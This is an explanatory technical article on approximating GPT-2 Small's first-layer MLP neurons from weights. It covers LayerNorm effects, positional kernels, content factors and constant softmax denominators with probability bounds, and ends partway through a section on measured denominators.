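# Analytic approximations of transformer MLP neurons from attention weights and token embeddings

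## What a neuron reads, and what a formula for it must approximate

A transformer language model turns a text into vectors, one for each position, and passes them through a stack of layers to predict what comes next. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. At each position, every neuron in the MLP receives a single number, its pre-activation, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. An analytic approximation of a neuron is a formula for the pre-activation in terms of the model's weights, simple enough that a person can see which words in the text raise or lower the pre-activation, and by how much.

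Such formulas belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer trained networks into computations that people can follow. The most fully worked example concerns the first layer of GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has about 124 million parameters, far fewer than current systems, but its weights are public and much earlier interpretability work uses it. For those two reasons, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) also chose it for their study of first-layer attention, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*.

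### The parts of the model

GPT-2 first cuts a text into tokens: whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, from a vocabulary of 50,257. It accepts up to 1,024 of them at once. Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector of 768 numbers, its token embedding, and each of the 1,024 positions has a position embedding of the same length. (These sizes are the defaults in the GPT-2 configuration that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, publishes.) If token $t_i$ stands at position $i$, the vector that enters the first layer there is the plain sum of the two:

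$$x_i = E[t_i] + P[i]$$

From then on, the model changes this vector only by adding the output of each attention head and MLP layer to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream.

Each layer has 12 attention heads that work in parallel. At position $n$, a head computes a query vector from that position, and a key vector and a value vector from every position up to and including $n$, each with 64 entries. A position's attention score is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by 8 (the square root of 64). A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. This gives the attention pattern, a set of weights over these positions that sum to 1. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, and an output matrix maps the average back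 to 768 numbers. Nothing nonlinear happens between the value matrix and the output matrix, so one can multiply them into a single matrix, the OV circuit, which determines what an attended token adds to the output.

The model applies LayerNorm to a copy of the residual stream before the attention heads and again before the MLP. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean from each entry, divides by the standard deviation of the entries (the LayerNorm scale), multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The division is the only step that is not a fixed affine map. Kamoda and colleagues show how to absorb the other steps into the neighbouring weight matrices without changing what the model computes. The formulas below assume this has been done and that each embedding's entries average zero.

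The first layer's MLP has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the residual stream. Neuron $j$ has 768 input weights $w_j$ and a bias $b_j$. Its pre-activation is the dot product of $w_j$ with the normalised residual stream, plus $b_j$. The neuron then applies GELU, a smooth nonlinear function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero.

### The exact formula

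With these parts in place, the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron takes one line. Write $\sigma_i$ for the LayerNorm scale of $x_i$, $A^h_{n,i}$ for the weight that head $h$ at position $n$ gives to position $i$, $W^h_{OV}$ for that head's OV circuit, and $S_n$ for the LayerNorm scale before the MLP. Then

$$z_j(n) \;=\; b_j \;+\; \frac{1}{S_n}\left[\; x_n\cdot w_j \;+\; c_j \;+\; \sum_{h}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A^h_{n,i}\,\frac{x_i W^h_{OV}}{\sigma_i}\cdot w_j \;\right]$$

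The direct term, $x_n\cdot w_j$, depends only on the current token and its position. The constant $c_j$ collects the value and output biases of the attention layer; the value biases contribute a constant because the attention weights sum to 1. In the double sum, the factor $(x_i W^h_{OV}/\sigma_i)\cdot w_j$ is a fixed number for a given head, token and position, which anyone with the weights can compute. The attention weight determines how much of that number reaches the neuron. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, writes a single head's share the same way, as the attention-weighted average of these numbers, divided by $S_n$.

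The formula is exact, but at position 500 its double sum has 6,000 terms, which makes it hard to read. Its additive form goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who studied small attention-only transformers with at most two layers. They multiplied out the layers to write the whole model as a sum of paths from input tokens to output predictions. A one-layer model reduces to one table of token pairs for the direct path and two more for each head: one for which tokens attend to which, and one for how an attended token affects the prediction. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

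An appendix to the same work applies the expansion to MLP neurons. A single neuron takes the place of the output vocabulary, so the table for one neuron and one head is a list with one number per token, short enough for a person to sort and skim. Elhage and colleagues compare the neuron's separate set of weights for each attention head to the separate set that a neuron in an image convolutional network has for each relative position. They reported little success in finding neurons they could interpret, apart from some about 5 per cent of the way through a model that responded to clusters of short phrases.

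Their version of the formula leaves out biases and LayerNorm, and treats the attention pattern as given. Omitting the biases is harmless. The key bias has no effect on the attention weights, as Kamoda and colleagues point out, because it adds the same amount to every score for a given query, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax. The difficulty comes from LayerNorm and the attention pattern.

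### Why the first layer is the easy case

In the formula above, $x_i$ depends only on one token and its position, so there are about 51 million possible input vectors (50,257 tokens times 1,024 positions). For each vector, the weights alone determine the keys, the values and the scale $\sigma_i$.

This is no longer true one layer up. The vector at position $i$ now also includes the outputs of 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, so it depends on every token up to $i$, partly through GELU. Elhage and colleagues note that the linear expansion therefore stops at the first MLP. The post *Simply reverse engineering GPT2-small layer 0 part 1* begins at the bottom of the model because tokens have not interacted before the first attention block.

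The restriction also means that a first-layer neuron can detect the topic or language of a text only from individual tokens and their positions, weighted by attention. There is no earlier layer to detect phrases that the neuron could use.

### Where linearity fails

If the pre-activation were a linear function of the tokens, each token at each position would add a fixed amount regardless of the rest of the text, and one table of these amounts would describe the neuron completely. Three steps make the pre-activation nonlinear, to different degrees: the LayerNorm before attention, the softmax, and the LayerNorm before the MLP.

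**LayerNorm before attention.** The scale $\sigma_i$ depends jointly on the token and the position, so $x_i/\sigma_i$ does not split into a token part and a position part. The values can still be tabulated exactly, but the table must cover every token-position pair, which makes it 1,024 times longer than a table over tokens alone. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues avoid this problem because they feed position information only into the queries and keys, so each token embedding can be normalised once. That shortcut is not exact for GPT-2, which adds position embeddings before the LayerNorm.

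The error from treating $\sigma_i$ as constant depends on how much it varies. Gibson's earlier 2025 post, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, puts the scale between 0.15 and 0.175, about 8 per cent either side of the midpoint, and so treats the LayerNorm as linear. The later paper reports wider variation: the length of the summed embedding, which is proportional to the scale, varies by about 20 per cent either way across tokens at a fixed position. Kamoda and colleagues found the largest exceptions at the ends of the context window. The variance of the position embeddings is nearly level across most positions, but exceptionally high at the first and very low at the last. By their account, attention scores towards the first position would be negative without LayerNorm, and the large divisor there shrinks them towards zero, which lets the first token draw unusually high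 attention in some heads. A formula with one constant scale would miss this effect.

**The softmax.** Write $s^h_{n,i}$ for the attention score. The attention weight is

$$A^h_{n,i} = \frac{e^{s^h_{n,i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s^h_{n,j}}}$$

The numerator involves only the current token, the attended token and their positions, but the denominator involves every token so far. (The next section separates the numerator's positional part from its content part.) If three tokens have exponentiated scores of 1, 1 and 2, their attention weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If a token with an exponentiated score of 6 replaces the third, the weights become 0.125, 0.125 and 0.75. The first token's weight has halved, although neither the token nor its position has changed. This dependence on the other tokens is the serious obstacle, because a table of single tokens cannot record it.

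**LayerNorm before the MLP.** The scale $S_n$ is the standard deviation of the residual stream after all twelve heads have added their outputs to it, so it too depends on the whole text so far. It is the mildest of the three steps because, at any one position, it divides everything in the brackets by the same positive number, which preserves the sign of each contribution and the ratio between any two. It can still affect whether the neuron fires, because it does not divide the bias $b_j$. Gibson reports that $S_n$ varies little for a given current token and position, and replaces it with a function of those two.

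### Measuring, approximating and ignoring

There are broadly three things to do about each of these steps.

One can run the model on a text, record the attention patterns and the scales, and put the recorded values into the formula. The result is exact for that run, and every term belongs to a particular token and head. Elhage and colleagues also hold attention patterns at recorded values to make an attention-only model linear. This method helps explain an activation that has already happened, but it is of little use for the next text, where the attention patterns will be different.

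A formula can approximate a neuron from the weights by replacing the true quantity with one that depends on fewer tokens. The formula then applies to any text, but it introduces an error that has to be measured.

One can also ignore $\sigma_i$. Elhage and colleagues openly ignore LayerNorm to keep their equations clean, and Kamoda and colleagues list later work that either ignored LayerNorm in GPT-2 or removed it by further training. In the formula above, though, the only sensible way to ignore $\sigma_i$ is to treat it as a constant, because it is not close to 1. At a scale of about 0.16, omitting the division would shrink every head's contribution roughly sixfold relative to the direct term, which has no such divisor.

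Gibson's method for GPT-2 Small approximates both LayerNorm scales and the numerators of the attention weights from the model's parameters, but measures the softmax denominators on one sample text, the calibration text. In a second post, *Positional kernels of attention heads* (2025), Gibson argues that for these heads the denominator is a property of the surrounding text as a whole, so deriving it requires some information about typical text in addition to the weights.

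### What a formula adds to a list of texts

The usual way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run the model over a large corpus, collect the passages where the neuron is most active and look for a common theme. This needs no algebra and has no approximation error, because it uses the real activations. But it shows only the neuron's highest activations, and only on text in the corpus. Gibson cites earlier work on "interpretability illusions", where a pattern that seems to come from the model is actually due to the dataset.

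A formula gives a number for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that lower the pre-activation. One of the neurons in Gibson's paper is active on British and other Commonwealth English. A list of its top passages would show British texts, but not whether American spellings lower the pre-activation or just fail to raise it. The formula shows that they lower it. A researcher can also test the formula by changing one word in a passage, predicting the effect on the pre-activation, and running the model to check.

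Elhage and colleagues warn that such weights can mislead in the same way as regression coefficients on correlated variables, since a head may show no effect for a token simply because another head already produces that effect. Gibson's statement that the results are properties of the model and not of the dataset is also slightly too strong, because the calibration text is data. But once Gibson has fixed the position and the current token, the text supplies only six numbers, one softmax denominator for each of the six heads in the formula.

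## Separating position from content in the attention scores

An attention weight depends on which token a head attends to and on where that token stands. To describe a neuron with a readable list of tokens, one has to pull these two influences apart. In a transformer without LayerNorm this would take no approximation at all. Write $q_n$ for a head's query vector at position $n$ and $W_K$ for its key matrix. The key at position $i$ would be $(E[t_i]+P[i])W_K$, and the exponentiated attention score would be

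$$e^{\,q_n\cdot (E[t_i]+P[i])W_K/8} \;=\; e^{\,q_n\cdot P[i]W_K/8}\;\times\; e^{\,q_n\cdot E[t_i]W_K/8}$$

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the result has one factor for the position and one for the token. Only the keys make this separation difficult. In the first layer, the query depends only on the current token and $n$, and it is the same for every key. We can compute it exactly, including its LayerNorm.

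The product holds exactly in some modified versions of GPT-2. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) gave the GPT-2 models some extra training while replacing LayerNorm's divisor with a fixed number. They replaced one LayerNorm at a time, because replacing all of them at once damaged the models irreparably. GPT-2 Small needed 300 training steps, and its final prediction error (cross-entropy loss) on held-out web text was 0.07 higher than that of a copy given the same training with its LayerNorms intact. The researchers warn that the new models are similar to the originals internally but not identical. Because the extra training changes the weights, a formula for GPT-2 Small as OpenAI released it still has to account for the division.

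### What the division does to the keys

The actual key in GPT-2's first layer is

$$k_i \;=\; \sqrt{768}\;\frac{(E[t_i]+P[i])\,W_K}{|E[t_i]+P[i]|}$$

where the bars stand for the length (norm) of a vector. This length is the LayerNorm scale $\sigma_i$ multiplied by $\sqrt{768}$, so it depends on the token and the position together.

Suppose that a position vector adds 5 to the attention score when the combined token and position vector has average length. If a token makes the combined vector 20 per cent longer, the same position vector adds only about 4.2, which reduces its factor in the exponentiated score by more than half. The effect of a position therefore depends on which token occupies it, so any single list of positional factors is only approximate.

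### Gibson's approximation of the keys

Gibson fixes the attending position $n$ and replaces each key by a sum of two vectors:

$$k_i \;\approx\; \underbrace{\sqrt{768}\,\frac{(E[t_i]+P[n])\,W_K}{|E[t_i]+P[n]|}}_{\text{content part } k^{\text{con}}_n(t_i)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sqrt{768}\,\frac{(P[i]-P[n])\,W_K}{\sqrt{|P[i]|^2+C^2}}}_{\text{positional part } k^{\text{pos}}_{n,i}}$$

The content part is exactly the key that the token $t_i$ would have at position $n$, so for a fixed $n$ it depends only on the token.

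The positional part corrects for the token being at position $i$ instead. Its numerator doesn't depend on the token, but the correct divisor would, so Gibson substitutes an estimate of the combined length, calculated from the length of the position vector and a constant $C$. This constant is the midpoint of the range of token embedding lengths across the vocabulary, which Gibson's second post gives as 3.5.

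It may look odd that $P[n]$ appears in both parts, once added and once subtracted. The reason becomes clear from the error. Write $\ell_i$ for the true combined length $|E[t_i]+P[i]|$, $\ell'_i$ for the length $|E[t_i]+P[n]|$ in the content part, and $\hat\ell_i$ for the estimate in the positional part. A line of algebra gives the true key minus the approximate one:

$$\sqrt{768}\left[(E[t_i]+P[n])W_K\left(\frac{1}{\ell_i}-\frac{1}{\ell'_i}\right)+(P[i]-P[n])W_K\left(\frac{1}{\ell_i}-\frac{1}{\hat\ell_i}\right)\right]$$

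The content error is small when moving the token from $i$ to $n$ hardly changes the combined length. The estimate $\hat\ell_i$ is much rougher, but it only multiplies the difference between two position vectors, and that difference shrinks as $i$ approaches $n$. At $i=n$ both errors are zero, so the key is exact.

A more obvious split, with the token embedding in one part and all of $P[i]$ in the other, would apply the rough estimate to the entire position vector, even for the nearest tokens. In the example above, a length 20 per cent above the estimate would put the score off by about 0.8, which multiplies the exponentiated score by about 2.3, whatever the score was. The absolute error therefore has to be small wherever a head puts most of its attention. Gibson reports that most first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small put most of their attention on the previous 50 tokens.

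Moving $P[n]$ into the content part also makes sense because its effect depends on the token. If every token produced the same combined length, $P[n]$ would add the same amount to every score and the softmax would cancel it. It changes the attention weights only because some tokens have longer embeddings than others.

### Why the lengths behave

The estimate $\hat\ell_i$ comes from Pythagoras' theorem, which gives the length of the sum of two perpendicular vectors. Gibson found that token and position embeddings are nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.15 at every position. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.15 makes the sum about 7 per cent longer than the theorem predicts.

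Other measurements agree. Kamoda and colleagues found that the average absolute covariance between token and position embeddings in GPT-2 is 46 times smaller than the average variance of a token embedding. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) averaged GPT-2's internal vectors over many texts to get a component for each position, and over positions to get a component for each text. The cosine between the two kinds averaged about 0.05 across layers on OpenWebText, an open re-creation of GPT-2's training corpus. Each text component averages over many tokens, so this result supports the claim about single embeddings only indirectly. These small values should not be very surprising, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, so the embeddings would be nearly perpendicular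 unless training had aligned them.

The content part relies instead on the fact that position vectors change length slowly. In Gibson's first post, their length is about 3.35 for all positions past 100. Moving a token by 50 places therefore leaves the combined length almost unchanged.

Kamoda and colleagues' variances for the first and last position embeddings imply that the two ends of the context window are exceptions. Baroni and colleagues left out the first position and all end-of-text tokens when they set a target for the scale during training, because the variance there was consistently higher. The approximation should therefore do worst on attention to the first token, where the model divides by a much larger length than the content part does.

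The weakest part of the approximation is the constant $C$, which uses one value for all tokens even though their combined length varies by 20 per cent. This variation follows word frequency. Kamoda and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of its embedding, so rare tokens tend to have longer embeddings. A midpoint taken over the vocabulary weights rare and common tokens equally, and is probably too high for ordinary text. With $C=3.5$ and a position length of 3.35, the estimated combined length is about 4.84. That corresponds to a LayerNorm scale of 0.175, the top of the range in Gibson's first post. If typical tokens sit in the middle of that range, the positional part is about 7 per cent too weak. This error is minor because it affects only the difference between $P[i]$ and $P[n]$.

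### Positional kernels and content factors

With the keys written as a sum, the exponentiated score is again a product. Gibson defines the positional kernel of head $h$ as the softmax of the positional scores alone, and the content factor of a token $t$ as the exponential of its content score:

$$\mathrm{pos}^h_{n,i}=\frac{e^{\,q_n\cdot k^{\text{pos}}_{n,i}/8}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\,q_n\cdot k^{\text{pos}}_{n,j}/8}}\qquad\qquad f^h_n(t)=e^{\,q_n\cdot k^{\text{con}}_n(t)/8}$$

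To get the attention pattern, put the approximate keys into the ordinary softmax and divide the numerator and the denominator by the sum of the exponentiated positional scores. The positional factors then sum to 1, and the result is

$$A^h_{n,i}\;\approx\;\frac{\mathrm{pos}^h_{n,i}\;f^h_n(t_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{pos}^h_{n,j}\;f^h_n(t_j)}$$

If every token in the text were the same, the content factors would cancel and the attention pattern would equal the kernel. When the tokens differ, their content factors reweight the kernel. For example, if the kernel is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over three positions and the content factors are 1, 1 and 4, the products are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. Dividing by their sum, 1.6, gives attention weights of about 0.31, 0.19 and 0.5, so the third position gets half the attention despite having the smallest kernel weight.

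Both factors depend on the current token through the query, so one computes them for a chosen $n$ and current token. At position 500, an exact table of scores for one head and one current token has about 25 million entries, one for each combination of vocabulary item and position, while the kernel and the content factors together have about 51,000. The softmax denominator in the formula is not split and still sums over the whole text, but Gibson later replaces it with a constant.

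### The shapes of the kernels

Gibson plotted the kernels of the first-layer heads of GPT-2 Small at position 500, with "the" as the current token, and found three types. Slowly decaying kernels spread over tens of previous tokens. Local kernels concentrate on the closest few tokens. Uniform kernels give roughly equal weight to every position so far.

A kernel describes only the part of attention that comes from position. A head with a uniform kernel can put nearly all its attention on one token if that token's content factor is large enough. The six slowly decaying heads suit an averaging formula because they have both broad kernels and fairly moderate content factors.

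The kernels tend to keep their shape as $n$ moves along the text, so they depend mostly on the distance between the two positions. They also depend only weakly on the current token, so a head can be called "local" or "slowly decaying" without naming the token that attends. Linear positional scores could explain the dependence on distance. If the scores rise linearly towards $n$, with slope $a$ per token, the kernel is proportional to $e^{-a(n-i)}$, which decays exponentially and depends only on the distance $n-i$. A slope of 0.02 gives a decay over about 50 tokens, the figure in Gibson's first post for the six heads.

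Song and Zhong attribute the tendency to attend to nearby tokens to the smoothness of the position vectors. In GPT-2, these vectors lie along a smooth curve in a space of roughly a dozen dimensions, so neighbouring positions get similar scores. If the positional score peaks at the current position, its neighbours must also score highly. In more than 43 per cent of GPT-2's heads across all layers, the positional score peaks at the current position for more than 80 per cent of positions.

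### How close the approximate patterns come

To test the key approximation, Gibson drew 100 random texts from OpenWebText and, for the six slowly decaying heads, computed the attention pattern at every position twice, once with the true keys and once with the approximate ones. The measure of disagreement is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|A^{\text{approx}}_{n,i}-A_{n,i}\right|$$

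which equals the share of attention one would have to move to turn one pattern into the other. The typical distance was 0.05.

So 95 per cent of the attention is on the right positions. Some positions together get 5 per cent of the total too much and others 5 per cent too little, so the average error, weighted by each position's share of attention, is about 10 per cent of the attention weight. This is a small error for a neuron that sums over dozens of tokens, as long as the misplaced attention doesn't systematically favour tokens that push the neuron in one direction. The error could be larger for a neuron that depends on a single token.

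The test isolates the LayerNorm problem because Gibson computed the softmax denominators separately for each text, so the 0.05 includes no error from holding them constant. The 0.05 is a typical value for the six heads tested, not an upper limit.

### The cruder version: one scale for everything

The main derivation in Gibson's first post treats the LayerNorm scale as constant, which turns the keys into plain sums and gives the product form directly. Baroni and colleagues describe this as the usual way for interpretability researchers to handle LayerNorm, but show that it can cause large errors. When they held the scale fixed at the final LayerNorm of the original GPT-2 Small, their estimates of each attention head's direct effect on the output were off by about half the average size of the true effects.

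The scale varies less in the first attention layer, so it distorts the scores less there. The distortion also depends on the size of the score being divided. An appendix to the first post works this out for the current token "the". The combined length differs from its average by at most 15 per cent, and the positional score near the current position is about 0 when $n$ is 500 and about 5 when $n$ is 1,000. The distortion is therefore almost zero in the middle of the context window, but towards the end a 15 per cent error in the divisor shifts the score by about 0.75, enough to double or halve an attention weight.

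The appendix fixes this with a series expansion, which multiplies each token's factor by a correction that grows with the positional score at $n$. The later key approximation is neater. It includes $P[n]$ in the content part, divided by a length that includes the actual token, so the content factor already contains the correction.

### An exact decomposition into six terms

Kamoda and colleagues split the same attention scores and kept LayerNorm exact. The score contains a product of the two normalised vectors, $x_n/\sigma_n$ and $x_i/\sigma_i$, and a product of the query bias with $x_i/\sigma_i$. Each vector is a token embedding plus a position embedding, so multiplying out gives four terms from the first product and two from the second.

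| Term | Divided by | Corresponding factor in Gibson's split |
|---|---|---|
| current token × attended token | $\sigma_n\sigma_i$ | content factor |
| current position × attended token | $\sigma_n\sigma_i$ | content factor |
| query bias × attended token | $\sigma_i$ | content factor |
| current token × attended position | $\sigma_n\sigma_i$ | positional kernel |
| current position × attended position | $\sigma_n\sigma_i$ | positional kernel |
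| query bias × attended position | $\sigma_i$ | positional kernel |

(The correspondence ignores the $P[n]$ that Gibson moves from the kernel to the content factor.)

The six terms add up to the true score, apart from a constant that the softmax cancels, but they don't fully separate position from content. Every positional term is still divided by $\sigma_i$, which depends on the attended token. To draw a positional term as a curve, Kamoda and colleagues had to average $\sigma_i$ over the vocabulary, and they added curves for its largest and smallest values. They therefore approximate only when reading a term as a function of position. Gibson approximates earlier, in the keys, which lets the scores split into two factors that can be tabulated separately.

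The positional curves help to explain the kernels. The term for the query bias and the attended position rises almost steadily along the text. A head can't attend to later positions, so a steady rise always favours the most recent tokens. Kamoda and colleagues compare it to ALiBi, which has a built-in penalty on each score proportional to the token's distance; GPT-2 learned something similar in training. The term for the two positions oscillates, but it is also high near the current position. When the researchers added the two terms and took the softmax, the weight gathered on nearby tokens and the waves almost disappeared, because exponentiation shrinks a peak a few units below the maximum to nearly nothing.

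That softmax is nearly Gibson's positional kernel. It lacks only the term for the current token and the attended position, which is the only term through which the current token's identity can change the kernel's shape. Kamoda and colleagues subtracted each term from the scores in turn and measured how much the attention pattern changed. Subtracting the missing term had little effect, as did subtracting the term for the current position and the attended token. This fits Gibson's finding that kernels barely depend on the current token, although the two heads that Kamoda and colleagues discuss in detail, 1 and 7, are not among the six slowly decaying heads.

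The term for the query bias and the attended token did matter. Before the softmax, it doesn't depend on the current token, so part of a token's content factor is a fixed preference of the head. The term tends to favour rare tokens, and its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1.

Kamoda and colleagues also compared the positional prediction with attention weights from OpenWebText at position 500. The prediction closely matched head 7, which helps join pieces of words, but not head 1, because that head's scores for repeats of the current token are much larger than its positional terms.

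## Replacing the softmax denominator with a constant

With the positional kernel and a list of content factors, one can look up the numerator of any attention weight. The denominator is harder, because it includes every token in the text so far:

$$D^h_n=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{pos}^h_{n,j}\,f^h_n(t_j)$$

Changing one token changes the softmax denominator $D^h_n$, which alters the attention weights of all the other tokens. If $D^h_n$ were the same for every text, this interaction would disappear, and each token would add an amount that depends only on its identity and position.

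A constant may approximate the denominator well. The kernel weights sum to 1, so the denominator is a weighted average of the content factors in the text, and averages over many items tend to be stable.

An error in the constant also has a limited effect. Replacing $D^h_n$ with a constant $c_h$ multiplies all of the head's attention weights by $D^h_n/c_h$. If the true denominator is 20 per cent above the constant, the formula overstates the head's output by 20 per cent, but the sign of each token's effect and the ratio between any two tokens' effects stay correct. With six heads, the errors can differ from head to head, which distorts their relative contributions.

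### The argument from independent draws

To see when the denominator should be stable, Gibson fixes the position $n$ and the current token (and with them the query), and models the earlier tokens as independent draws from a single distribution. The content factors of the earlier tokens are then independent random numbers with the same mean $\mu_h$ and the same variance, while the current token adds a known amount. The expected denominator is

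$$\bar D^h_n=\mathrm{pos}^h_{n,n}\,f^h_n(t_n)+(1-\mathrm{pos}^h_{n,n})\,\mu_h$$

The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, and multiplying a random number by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of that weight. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(D^h_n)=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left(\mathrm{pos}^h_{n,i}\right)^2\right)\mathrm{Var}\!\left(f^h_n\right)$$

The sum of squares measures how concentrated the kernel is. A kernel that gives equal weight to $m$ tokens has a sum of $m\times 1/m^2=1/m$, so *Positional kernels of attention heads* defines the effective token count as the reciprocal of the sum, leaving out the first few positions. The variance of the content factors measures how unequally the head weights different tokens. The denominator is steady when the kernel is broad and the content factors are similar.

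With a decaying kernel, the sum of squares levels off as the text gets longer, whereas with a uniform kernel it keeps shrinking. A kernel that decays exponentially over 50 tokens has an effective token count of about 100, whether the text has 500 tokens or 1,000. The standard deviation of the denominator therefore settles at about a tenth of the standard deviation of a single content factor.

### Bounding the chance of a large deviation

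Two standard inequalities turn this into a statement about probability. Chebyshev's inequality needs only the variance. For any deviation $\varepsilon$,

$$P\left(|D^h_n-\bar D^h_n|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le\frac{\sum_{i<n}(\mathrm{pos}^h_{n,i})^2\;\mathrm{Var}(f^h_n)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Hoeffding's inequality needs a range instead. If every content factor lies between $A$ and $B$, then

$$P\left(|D^h_n-\bar D^h_n|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{(B-A)^2\sum_{i<n}(\mathrm{pos}^h_{n,i})^2}\right)$$

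The appendix to Gibson's paper omits the leading 2 from the second bound. Without the 2, the bound is correct for deviations in one direction but not for two-sided deviations. For example, suppose a kernel puts all its weight on one earlier token, whose content factor is 0.5 or 2 with equal probability. The mean is 1.25, so the denominator always deviates by 0.75, but the bound without the 2 gives this a probability of at most 0.61.

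The following example compares a slowly decaying kernel with a local one. The content factors lie between 0.5 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the bounds are for a deviation of 0.3 or more. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from GPT-2.)

| | Decays over 50 tokens | Uniform over 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared kernel weights | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of the denominator | 0.03 | 0.13 |
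| Chebyshev bound | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Hoeffding bound | 0.0007 | 1.34 |

For the broad kernel, a deviation of 0.3 is very unlikely. For the local kernel, Hoeffding's bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, but Chebyshev's shows that the probability of such a deviation is at most 20 per cent.

Hoeffding's bound is tighter for the broad kernel, but it depends on the most extreme content factor in the vocabulary. If a single token had a factor of 10, the bound would rise to 1.64 and become useless, even if that token hardly ever occurred. Chebyshev's bound depends on the variance, which reflects how often each token occurs. If the same token made up one in 10,000 tokens, the variance would rise from 0.09 to about 0.098 and the bound would hardly change. Gibson acknowledges that bounds on the content factors can be loose and suggests that finer assumptions about their distribution would help.

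Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, proved that the output of softmax attention over many independent tokens approaches a fixed limit as the number of tokens grows. When the tokens follow a Gaussian distribution, that limit is a linear function of the query token plus a constant. The same difficulty arises in this more general setting because exponentiated scores can be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are too common for the usual inequalities to apply. Boursier and Boyer bound the numerator and the denominator separately when no score is extreme. Otherwise, they use the fact that the output of attention is an average of value vectors, so it can't be longer than the longest of them.

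A formula with a constant denominator loses that protection because its attention weights sum to $D^h_n/c_h$ instead of 1. A text that repeats a token with a very large content factor can therefore push the predicted output beyond anything the head could produce. The theorem also leaves out positional encodings, so a token's position doesn't affect its weight and the error vanishes in long texts, whereas some error always remains with a decaying kernel.

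### Words in real text are not independent

*Beyond word frequency* (2009) found that words in real text come in bursts separated by long lulls, whereas in a shuffled text the gaps between successive uses of a word would follow an exponential distribution. A word's frequency in a small sample therefore depends on where in the text the sample comes from. The slowly decaying heads effectively average over a small sample.

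Clusters make the denominator less stable if they cause neighbouring content factors to rise and fall together. For an exponentially decaying kernel, it is easy to calculate by how much. Suppose the correlation between the content factors of two tokens shrinks by a factor $\rho$ for each token of distance between them. In a long text, the variance is then

$$\frac{1+r\rho}{1-r\rho}$$

times what it would be under independence, where $r=e^{-1/50}\approx 0.98$ is the factor by which the kernel shrinks per token. If the correlation halves with each token, the variance roughly triples. If it falls by only 10 per cent per token, the variance is 16 times larger, and the 100 effective tokens are worth only about six independent ones. Local kernels suffer as well: at the same correlation, five equally weighted tokens are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. The broad kernel therefore keeps its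 advantage, but the standard deviation of its denominator is four times what independence predicts.

*Hoeffding's lemma for Markov Chains and its applications to statistical learning* (2018) extends Hoeffding's inequality to Markov chains, in which each item depends on the past only through the item just before it. The extension allows a different bounded function at each step, which is necessary here because each position has its own kernel weight. It reduces to the ordinary inequality when a measure of the chain's dependence is zero. *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (2026) describes a related inequality whose constants grow with the chain's mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the starting point no longer matters. The argument from independent draws therefore still holds in a weaker form for sequences with short-lived dependence. But a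 topic or writing style can last for a whole article, so any such guarantee is weak for real text.

The damage also depends on which words cluster. Bursts of topic words do no harm if a head gives them about the same content factors as the words they displace. Stop words, common words such as "the" and "of", matter more because they make up so much of any text. They seem to be fairly regular within a text. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) found that the Spanish words for "and" and "the" occur at almost the intervals that random placement predicts, while other words cluster. But *A complex network approach to stylometry* (2015) recounts Mosteller and Wallace's finding that the frequency of stop words differs enough between texts to identify a style. A head that is sensitive to stop words therefore probably has a fairly steady denominator within each text, but a different one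 from text to text.

The variance of the denominator over a corpus is the average variance within texts plus the variance of the texts' means. A broader kernel averages over more tokens, which reduces only the first part. Suppose a head gives stop words a content factor of 1.5 and all other tokens 0.8. The average factor is 1.15 in a text where half the tokens are stop words and 1.01 in a text where 30 per cent are. Using the first text's average as the constant would understate the head's output on the second by 12 per cent, no matter how many tokens the head averages over.

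The argument from independent draws explains why the denominator should be steady within a text, but not why two texts should share the same value. Gibson's explanation in the first post is that if content factors are unrelated to topic, replacing one topic's vocabulary with another's leaves the average roughly unchanged. Even random content factors would behave this way, so the model doesn't need to have learned this property. The explanation is plausible for changes of topic, but it doesn't cover a head that systematically favours or disfavours stop words.

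### The measured denominators

To measure how much the denominators vary in practice, Gibson puts the token "the" at the attending position, leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and calculates the denominator for each slowly decaying head. Because the current token is always the same, any difference at a given position comes from the surrounding text.

The first measurement follows the denominator along individual texts. Gibson divides each value by the average for that position over 1,000 texts from OpenWebText, to remove changes that all texts share, such as one over roughly the first 50 tokens. Gibson's first post attributes that change to the end-of-text token at the start of the sequence, whose large content factor raises the denominator until the kernel has decayed. After the division, the curve for each text is fairly level, as the argument predicts, but its height differs between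 texts, most visibly for a Java programming text in head 2. Gibson plots only a few texts, partly to keep the plots readable and partly because calculating the denominator at every position takes a lot of computation.
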